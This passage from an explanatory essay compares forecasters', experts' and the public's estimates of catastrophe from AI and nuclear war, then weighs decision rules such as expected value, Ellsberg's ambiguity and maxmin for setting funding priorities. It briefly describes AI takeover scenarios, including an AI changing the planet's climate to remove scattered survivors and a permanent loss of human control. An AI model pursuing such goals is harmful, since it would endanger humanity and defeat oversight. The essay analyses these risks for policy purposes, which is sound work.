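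The order changes because the superforecasters expected most nuclear catastrophes to leave survivors. Dividing their median extinction forecasts for 2100 by their median catastrophe forecasts gives only rough figures, but it suggests that about 1 in 54 nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with about 1 in 6 AI catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* reports that participants pointed out that a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and that people on the Arctic tundra or isolated Pacific islands would be unlikely targets.

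Remote populations are an obstacle to extinction from AI too. Some participants thought an AI would have little reason to devote the many resources it would take to hunt down millions of scattered people. Others replied that it wouldn't have to hunt them if it changed the environment for its own purposes, for instance by making the planet much colder. An AI might also keep pursuing a goal that required removing everyone, whereas a nuclear war would presumably stop once the governments fighting it had collapsed.

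The superforecasters rated nuclear war a likelier cause of catastrophe than AI, but that ranking is not very secure. Their medians for 2100 differ by less than a factor of two, and XPT teams found that the choice of which past events to count could change a nuclear estimate by a factor of ten or more. Participants most often counted zero past nuclear catastrophes, since the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than 10 percent of humanity. Others counted every hostile use of a nuclear weapon, which gave them one or two events in 77 years. Participants also disagreed about nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Some thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that even a global nuclear war would.

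The experts ranked AI higher than the superforecasters did, but their published medians come from different people, because AI experts estimated the risk from AI and nuclear experts estimated the risk from nuclear weapons. The AI experts gave a 12 percent chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, while the nuclear experts gave an 8 percent chance of one caused by nuclear weapons. AI also ranked higher for extinction by 2100. For 2030, the nuclear experts' estimate of a global catastrophe was higher, at 1 percent against 0.35 percent, and both groups gave a 0.02 percent chance of extinction. AI could rank higher at the later dates partly because the AI experts were more pessimistic people. The participants' track records don't help us choose between the experts' ranking and the superforecasters'.

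People agree less about second place. The superforecasters thought extinction from nuclear war was about seven times as likely as extinction from an engineered pathogen, while Ord thought existential catastrophe was 33 times as likely from an engineered pandemic as from nuclear war. Ord's figure for AI is 100 times his figure for nuclear war, but the superforecasters' is only five times theirs, so Hadshar is too generous in writing that they agree on the ratios between AI, nuclear war and natural causes. The superforecasters put the chance of a global catastrophe from biological risks by 2100 at 1.8 percent, almost the same as from AI.

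Participants also ranked the risks by dividing up money. Asked how they would spend an extra $10,000 on preventing existential catastrophe, both superforecasters and experts gave the largest share to AI. In the survey after the tournament, when superforecasters were asked how they would divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on preventing catastrophes, they put nuclear war first and AI second. Hadshar suggests that they considered AI underfunded at the time but still thought nuclear war deserved more money in total.

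### If AI progress is rapid

The XPT forecasts date from October 2022 at the latest, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and AI has since advanced faster than most forecasters expected. The tournament's final survey suggests that the superforecasters would have raised their estimates in response. Hadshar reports that their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 percent to 1 percent when they assumed that artificial general intelligence, AI that can fully replace human labor, would arrive by 2070.

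That increase may not be real. The follow-up question asked about "human extinction" without specifying that AI caused it, and the superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause was already 1 percent in the tournament, without any assumption about AI. The AI experts' answers have the same problem. Their median on the follow-up question was 6 percent, the same as the median domain expert's estimate for extinction from any cause.

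LEAP provides better evidence. In its ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance of a global catastrophe directly caused by AI under two scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The experts' median answers follow.

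| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The median expert estimated a 15 percent chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 under rapid progress. The institute also divided each expert's estimate for AI by their estimate for all causes, to compare risks within each person's answers. The median share due to AI was about 67 percent under rapid progress and about 30 percent under slow progress.

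If AI accounts for more than half of the total, no other single cause can be larger. At least half of the experts therefore put AI first if progress is rapid. If progress is slow, AI's rank depends on how the rest of the total is divided. With a share of 30 percent, AI would come first if nuclear war, pandemics and everything else had about 23 percent each, but second if nuclear war alone had 40 percent.

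The experts don't seem to have expected other dangers to change much with the pace of progress. Under rapid progress, subtracting AI's 10 percent from the 15 percent total leaves about 5 percent for everything else. Under slow progress, if AI's 2 percent is about 30 percent of the total, the total is near 7 percent, which again leaves about 5 percent. This is rough arithmetic with medians, but it suggests that AI moves up the ranking because the experts think AI itself becomes more dangerous.

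In the XPT, the 95th-percentile estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 390,000 times the 5th-percentile estimate. Most of that spread affects the ranking less than a fivefold change in the AI estimate alone. A forecaster who multiplies her estimates for every risk by a thousand still ranks them in the same order, but multiplying only her AI estimate by five can move AI above nuclear war.

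The shares also depend on which disasters people count as AI disasters. A forecaster who thinks AI will play a part in every catastrophe will rank AI first almost by definition, even if they expect no more deaths than other forecasters do.

Although the superforecasters gave lower estimates for the worst outcomes, they thought AI would probably cause a much smaller disaster. The median LEAP superforecaster gave a 70 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62 percent for the median expert. Both groups considered cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure the most likely causes.

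### What the public fears

In surveys, the public usually ranks nuclear war ahead of AI as a threat. In April 2023, the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 American adults about nine possible causes of human extinction. Seventy percent thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to end humanity, and 44 percent thought the same of AI. AI ranked fifth in how concerned people were, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change.

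In the summer of 2024, the research organization Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down, without a list to choose from, the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. After weighting the answers to match the population, it estimated that 58 percent of Britons would name climate change, 42 percent nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, 37 percent pandemics and 9 percent AI. In a 2023 YouGov poll that let Britons choose up to three causes from a list, 17 percent chose AI and 55 percent chose nuclear war. Seeing AI on a list may remind people of it or make it seem a less silly answer.

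More recently, the American public ranked the top risks in a similar order. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that in August of that year, 55 percent of 1,128 adults picked nuclear war as one of the three most likely causes of extinction, 34 percent picked climate change and 26 percent picked a pandemic.

A top-three list doesn't measure probability, however. Someone who gives nuclear war, climate change and pandemics a 6 percent chance each and AI 5 percent would leave AI off the list, though she considers it almost as dangerous. An earlier Rethink Priorities survey of Americans found a median estimate of around 15 percent for extinction from AI by 2100, which suggests that the public doesn't dismiss the risk. The college graduates who answered the XPT's public survey in percentages gave a median of 2 percent for both AI and nuclear war by 2100.

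Familiarity may explain some of nuclear war's lead. In the 2023 American poll, 66 percent were at least somewhat concerned that nuclear weapons would end the human race, but only 43 percent were that concerned about the human race ending when the question named no cause. As in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, naming a specific cause seems to have raised the answers. The effect may be larger for nuclear war because most people find it easier to picture than an AI takeover.

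In the same poll, 37 percent of people who never used AI tools were at least somewhat concerned about extinction from AI, compared with 63 percent of those who used them somewhat or very often. Concern about nuclear weapons was 69 percent in the first group and 70 percent in the second, so regular users were almost as concerned about AI as about nuclear weapons. The poll can't show that using AI makes people worry about it, because younger adults were also twice as likely as older ones to be concerned about AI.

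### Choosing the people and the average

Organizers can change the ranking by inviting different people. Grilo's tenfold gap between AI and nuclear war combines estimates from superforecasters and experts. The superforecasters' own medians for 2100 differed only fivefold. Most of the rest of the gap probably comes from the experts, who included more than twice as many AI specialists as nuclear specialists. With more nuclear experts and fewer AI experts, AI's lead might have been smaller.

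The experts' ties to effective altruism are less clearly a source of bias here. Ord, whose book is influential in the movement, ranks nuclear war far below AI. But the XPT's nuclear experts put the risk of extinction from nuclear weapons at more than five times his figure for existential catastrophe from nuclear war, which is a broader outcome. They had not simply copied the movement's best-known estimates. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement found the high nuclear estimate surprising, given how many of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup.

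LEAP recruited more widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. But they are still experts on AI, so they estimate the risks of nuclear war and pandemics as outsiders. People who believe AI is the greatest danger are also more likely to choose a career studying it, just as people who fear nuclear war may become arms control specialists. A fairer test would put LEAP's questions to equally large panels of nuclear and biological experts, then compare the share each panel assigned to AI.

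AI's lead can look smaller when only some forecasters are counted. Among the fifth of superforecasters who best predicted other participants' answers, the median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088 percent, barely above the 0.074 percent median for nuclear war among all superforecasters. But the top fifth gave lower estimates for every risk, so we would need their own median for nuclear war to know how they ranked the two.

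The choice of average matters less for extinction. In Grilo's figures, AI's yearly extinction risk is 10 times the nuclear risk by the median, and about 6 times by either the ordinary or the geometric mean.

The superforecasters' medians for a global catastrophe are much closer together, so a few very high estimates could reverse the order when the estimates are averaged. Suppose nine people give 1 percent for AI and 3 percent for nuclear war, and the tenth person gives 40 percent for AI and 5 percent for nuclear war. AI then ranks first, with a mean of 4.9 percent compared with 3.2 percent for nuclear war, although nine of the ten think nuclear war is the greater danger.

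## How should priorities be set when the estimates disagree this much?

A government can often choose between reducing AI risk and reducing the risk of nuclear war without deciding whose estimate of AI risk is right. Most rules for choosing under uncertainty put AI first because the high estimates determine the result, while a rule that requires an assured benefit puts nuclear war first. Any of these rules can still lead to the wrong project if the government compares only the size of the risks and ignores how much of each risk money can remove.

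### One unit of money

Suppose a government has a fixed sum to spend on preventing either an AI catastrophe or a nuclear one, which it considers equally bad. It estimates the nuclear risk at 0.5 percent by 2100, close to the median of the XPT's nuclear experts. The AI risk is either 20 percent or 0.12 percent, the final medians of the concerned participants and the skeptics, respectively, in the 2023 adversarial collaboration. Assume the money would reduce either risk by 1 percent of its current level, so an AI risk of 20 percent would fall to 19.8 percent. The table shows the reduction in percentage points for each estimate.

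| Money goes to | If AI risk is 20% | If AI risk is 0.12% |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.2 | 0.0012 |
| Nuclear war | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The usual approach is to maximize expected value, which means weighting each estimate by how credible it is. A government that finds both AI estimates equally credible gets

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.12% = 10.06%

Money spent on AI then removes 0.1006 points on average, 20 times as much as money spent on nuclear war. The high estimate doesn't need anything like equal weight for AI to come first. If its weight is w, the two risks are equal when

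w × 20% + (1 − w) × 0.12% = 0.5%, so w ≈ 1.9%

AI therefore comes first once the high estimate gets about 2 percent of the weight.

The low estimate contributes only 0.06 of the 10.06 percent, so the average would still be about 10 percent if the skeptics divided their figure by a thousand. But it would fall to 5.06 percent if the concerned group halved theirs. Most of the extra spread in the XPT's AI estimates was among the low answers, which have almost no effect on the average.

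One objection to averaging the estimates is that it lets a small minority set priorities. If the government trusts 100 forecasters equally and 98 of them say 0.12 percent, two who say 20 percent raise the average to 0.52 percent. A single forecaster could raise it even more by saying 50 percent, so averaging gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that people who place an enormous value on all the lives that extinction would prevent will always put existential risk first, however unlikely it is. They compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance that God exists makes belief worthwhile, because the reward is infinite.

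The comparison with Pascal is a stronger objection to choosing AI safety over malaria nets than to choosing it over another danger that would destroy the same future. In the second case, the value of that future cancels out and only the probabilities matter. A 2 percent chance is also not minute. If two of 100 engineers gave a bridge a 20 percent chance of collapsing, the city should inspect it. If the city relied on the median estimate, 49 engineers could give that warning without changing the result.

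The worry about exaggeration is harder to dismiss. The government can give less weight to forecasters who can't explain their numbers, but it can't check anyone's estimate of extinction risk against a track record.

The argument also has less force for the skeptics. Someone whose overall estimate is 0.12 percent can't consistently give the 20 percent figure more than 0.6 percent of the weight, since 0.6 percent of 20 is 0.12. She can put nuclear war first without making a mistake in arithmetic. The calculation is meant for outsiders who don't know which group to believe.

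### Ellsberg's urns

An expected value calculation gives the same result whether a probability is known or averaged from two conflicting guesses. Daniel Ellsberg showed in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) that many people refuse to treat these cases alike, even in simple bets.

Ellsberg described two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. One has 50 of each color, while the other has an unknown mixture. You win $100 if you draw the color you bet on. Most people don't care which color they bet on in either urn. But whether they bet on red or black, they would rather draw from the 50-50 urn.

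No probabilities can explain both preferences. If red is less likely in the unknown urn than in the known one, its probability there is below 50 percent. The probability of black there must then be above 50 percent, so a person betting on black should choose the unknown urn.

Ellsberg's other example uses a single urn with 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow balls in unknown proportions. People commonly prefer betting on red to betting on black, but prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". Adding yellow to both bets reverses their choice, even though a yellow ball pays the same in each.

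Ellsberg gathered these answers informally, though he cites a nearly identical experiment by John Chipman that had similar results. He was most struck that thoughtful people kept their choices after he pointed out the conflict. One of them was the statistician L. J. Savage, whose answers violated his own axioms of rational choice.

Ellsberg called the missing factor ambiguity, which depends on how much information people have, how reliable it is and whether it is consistent. He listed wide disagreement between individuals as one sign of ambiguity, so AI risk would surely count as ambiguous.

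### The worst estimate and the assured benefit

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, turned this reluctance into an exact rule. A person who knows too little to settle on one probability keeps a set of them. She calculates each option's expected value under every probability in the set, then chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest. A bet on the known urn has an expected value of $50. If the unknown urn could hold from 0 to 100 red balls, a bet on either color there has a lowest expected value of $0.

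Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet five conditions chooses as if she were following this rule. The most distinctive condition is that if she likes two bets equally, she must like a mixture of them at least as much. With the unknown urn, she could hedge by tossing a coin to decide whether to bet on red or black, which gives her a 50 percent chance of winning whatever the urn contains. The proof is a reason to take the rule seriously, but a government using it would still have to decide which estimates of AI risk belong in the set.

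Suppose the government in the two-risk example wants to limit the total danger. The next table shows the sum of the AI and nuclear risks that remain after the government has spent the money, ignoring the small chance that both catastrophes happen.

| Money goes to | Total if AI risk is 20% | Total if AI risk is 0.12% |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 20.3% | 0.6188% |
| Nuclear war | 20.495% | 0.615% |

The worst-case total risk is 20.3 percent if the money goes to reducing AI risk and 20.495 percent if it goes to reducing the risk of nuclear war, so a funder guarding against the worst estimate would choose AI.

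Now suppose a donor cares about what her own money is sure to achieve. Money spent on reducing AI risk might remove as little as 0.0012 points of risk, while money spent on preventing nuclear war removes 0.005 points in either case. The same rule now favors preventing nuclear war, because she applies it to the benefit of her donation instead of the danger everyone faces.

The nuclear risk in this example is known exactly, which is unrealistic, but the reversal doesn't depend on that. The XPT's estimates of extinction risk ranged both higher and lower for AI than for nuclear war. If a government used both ranges, and a given amount of money removed the same share of either risk, guarding against the worst case would still favor spending on AI risk, while requiring an assured benefit would still favor spending on nuclear risk.

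A government does better to look at the total danger, since its citizens gain nothing from knowing which program saved them. *Better difference-making views* raises further objections to the rule that an action must be sure to make a difference. The rule gives special status to whatever would happen by default, and following it may mean doing nothing, because almost any action could backfire.

The demand for assurance also has to be nearly absolute before it changes the answer. Ellsberg proposed a milder rule that scores each option as

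p × (result on the best estimate) + (1 − p) × (worst reasonable result)

where p is the person's confidence in the best estimate. If the best estimate is the equal-weight average, AI removes 0.1006 points on that estimate and 0.0012 at worst. It beats nuclear war's 0.005 whenever p is above about 4 percent. With the 25 percent that Ellsberg used as an illustration, AI scores 0.026, five times as much as nuclear war.

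Supporters of expected value object that rules for guarding against the worst case count it twice, since the average already includes it. Ellsberg imagined a cautious person replying that he would trust his best guess when betting pennies but wants more protection when the stakes are high. The dispute matters only when the high AI estimate gets very little weight. If it gets 1 percent, the average AI risk is 0.32 percent and expected value puts nuclear war first, while guarding against the worst total still puts AI first.

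Another rule is to act only when one option is better under every estimate. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* contrasts this rule with comparing options by their lowest result. The rule gives no answer here, because spending on AI is better if the risk of AI catastrophe is 20 percent, and spending on nuclear war is better if it is 0.12 percent. A government that has to spend the money therefore needs another way to decide.

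### What better information is worth

In this example, research to resolve the disagreement would be worth surprisingly little, even though paying for it seems like a natural response to a disagreement this large.

Suppose a study could reveal the true AI risk before the government spends the money, and both estimates are equally credible. If the study finds 20 percent, the money goes to AI and removes 0.2 points. If it finds 0.12 percent, the money goes to nuclear war and removes 0.005 points. On average, the government can expect to remove

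0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.1025 points

Without the study, the government would spend the money on AI and remove 0.1006 points on average. Knowing the exact size of a risk whose possible values differ by a factor of 167 therefore improves the result by less than 2 percent, so the government shouldn't spend more than about 2 percent of its budget on the study.

The study changes the decision only if the AI risk turns out to be low, and then it prevents a loss of only 0.0038 points. A wider spread between the estimates would make the study only slightly more valuable. If the low estimate were a thousand times lower, the study's value would rise from 0.0019 to 0.0025 points.

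Information is worth more when the choice is close. If the high estimate gets 2 percent of the weight, AI and nuclear war are nearly tied, and the government can expect to remove 0.0052 points without the study and 0.0089 with it. The study would then be worth up to about 40 percent of the budget. Real research would be worth less, since it rarely settles a question so completely. Answering the best question that the adversarial collaboration found would narrow the gap between the two sides by only about 5 percent.

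Studying which defenses work may be a better investment than refining p(doom). In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor point out how little anyone knows about how criminals and other attackers actually use AI. They want governments to count the evidence a policy would produce as one of its benefits. A study of real attacks could show which defenses to fund even if no one changed their estimate of extinction risk.

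### Policies that help at any estimate

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather avoid this kind of calculation. They recommend policies that do more good than harm even if the existential risk from AI is negligible. Their examples include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, mandatory reporting of AI accidents and more technical expertise in government.

This advice is good but limited. People with very different estimates could agree on most of the list, but one reader of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* asked whether policies should also have to help if the risk is high. A reporting rule, for example, may do some good whatever the risk is and still be far too weak if the risk is 20 percent.

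Suppose strict licensing would halve the AI risk, at an economic cost that the government considers as bad as a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. If the risk is 20 percent, licensing removes 10 percentage points and is well worth the cost, but if the risk is 0.12 percent, it removes only 0.06 points, far too little to justify the cost. A reporting rule that removes 1 percent of the risk for almost nothing is worthwhile at both estimates. But if the government gives the two estimates equal weight, licensing has an average net benefit of about 4 points, 40 times that of the reporting rule.

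Licensing is worth its cost only if the average AI risk is above 2 percent, which requires giving the high estimate about 9.5 percent of the weight. That is five times the weight needed to rank AI above nuclear war. A government can therefore reasonably put AI first and still reject the most expensive measures for reducing AI risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that the loss of freedom is hard to express in points of risk. They also argue that a policy can help in one future and do harm in another. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, the restriction would concentrate power and leave many products with the same weaknesses. Releasing models openly has the opposite advantages and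 drawbacks.

Yet they recommend cautiously promoting open releases, while preparing to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. That goes beyond policies that would help whichever estimate is right. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so preparing to change course is of limited use here.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson argues that extraordinary measures, such as restricting what companies can release, are justified because AI develops dangerous abilities that even its makers don't foresee. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that openly available models are only months behind the best ones, so restrictions would delay access to those abilities only briefly. They would invest in resilience, the ability to withstand and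 recover from harm, for instance by securing hospitals and power grids and by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

Their case is strongest for attacks by people, where society can repair the damage and improve its defenses. It is weaker for a permanent loss of control, because nobody could recover from it. They also admit that resilience needs many agencies to work well together, and that the US government has a poor record of this.

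### The largest risk and the best use of money

So far, we have assumed that one unit of money removes 1 percent of either risk. AI ranks first as much because of this assumption as because of the estimates. With equal weights, the average AI risk is 20 times the nuclear risk, so money is better spent on preventing nuclear war if a unit removes 1 percent of the nuclear risk but less than 0.05 percent of the AI risk.

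Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, separates the size of a risk from how much spending can reduce it. American agencies typically value preventing one death at about $10 million, so removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. Even without counting future generations, that would justify a lot of spending if it reduced the risk.

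In Jones's main scenario, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction after ten years, spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP each year for the decade. But if the risk is the same and a year's GDP would eliminate only 10 percent of the removable part, the best policy under his equation is to spend nothing.

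Jones's model also shows that people who agree AI ranks first could still disagree completely about how much a government should spend on it. If we put the two AI estimates into his main scenario as risks over the decade, a 0.12 percent risk justifies no spending, and a 20 percent risk justifies spending about 46 percent of GDP a year. The 20 percent risk is far outside the range that Jones considered, so nobody should take the 46 percent as a budget proposal.

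Growiec and Prettner use a different model and conclude that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies substantial investment in AI safety, and that society should be willing to pay a great deal to avoid extinction. But Jones's example shows that willingness to pay for safety doesn't guarantee that anyone can supply it.

Priorities should also depend on how much has already been spent on each risk. The first researchers to work on a problem can usually take the most promising projects. If every doubling of spending removes the same share of a risk, an extra dollar achieves only a tenth as much in a field that already has ten times the money. An extra dollar could then do more good against a smaller but neglected danger.

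A larger AI risk may also be harder to reduce. Someone might estimate a high risk because she thinks alignment is close to impossible, in which case she should expect little from another research grant. Suppose a unit of money removes 1 percent of the AI risk if that risk is 0.12 percent, but only 0.02 percent of it if the risk is 20 percent. Spending on AI then removes 0.0012 percentage points of risk in the first case and 0.004 in the second. Spending the same money on nuclear war removes 0.005 points, so it is the better use of money whichever estimate is right.

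A government that averaged the risk and the effectiveness separately would multiply an average risk of 10.06 percent by an average effectiveness of 0.51 percent. It would then expect to remove 0.051 percentage points of risk, about 20 times the true average of 0.0026.

Someone might also think the risk is high because companies are neglecting cheap precautions, in which case they would expect extra money to achieve more than usual. Or they might consider technical research hopeless but think a campaign for an international treaty has a real chance. Nobody seems to have published a survey in which the same people estimate both how large the AI risk is and how much of it a given sum would remove. Without estimates of what spending would achieve, even a government with a reliable p(doom) would be unsure where to spend its next dollar.
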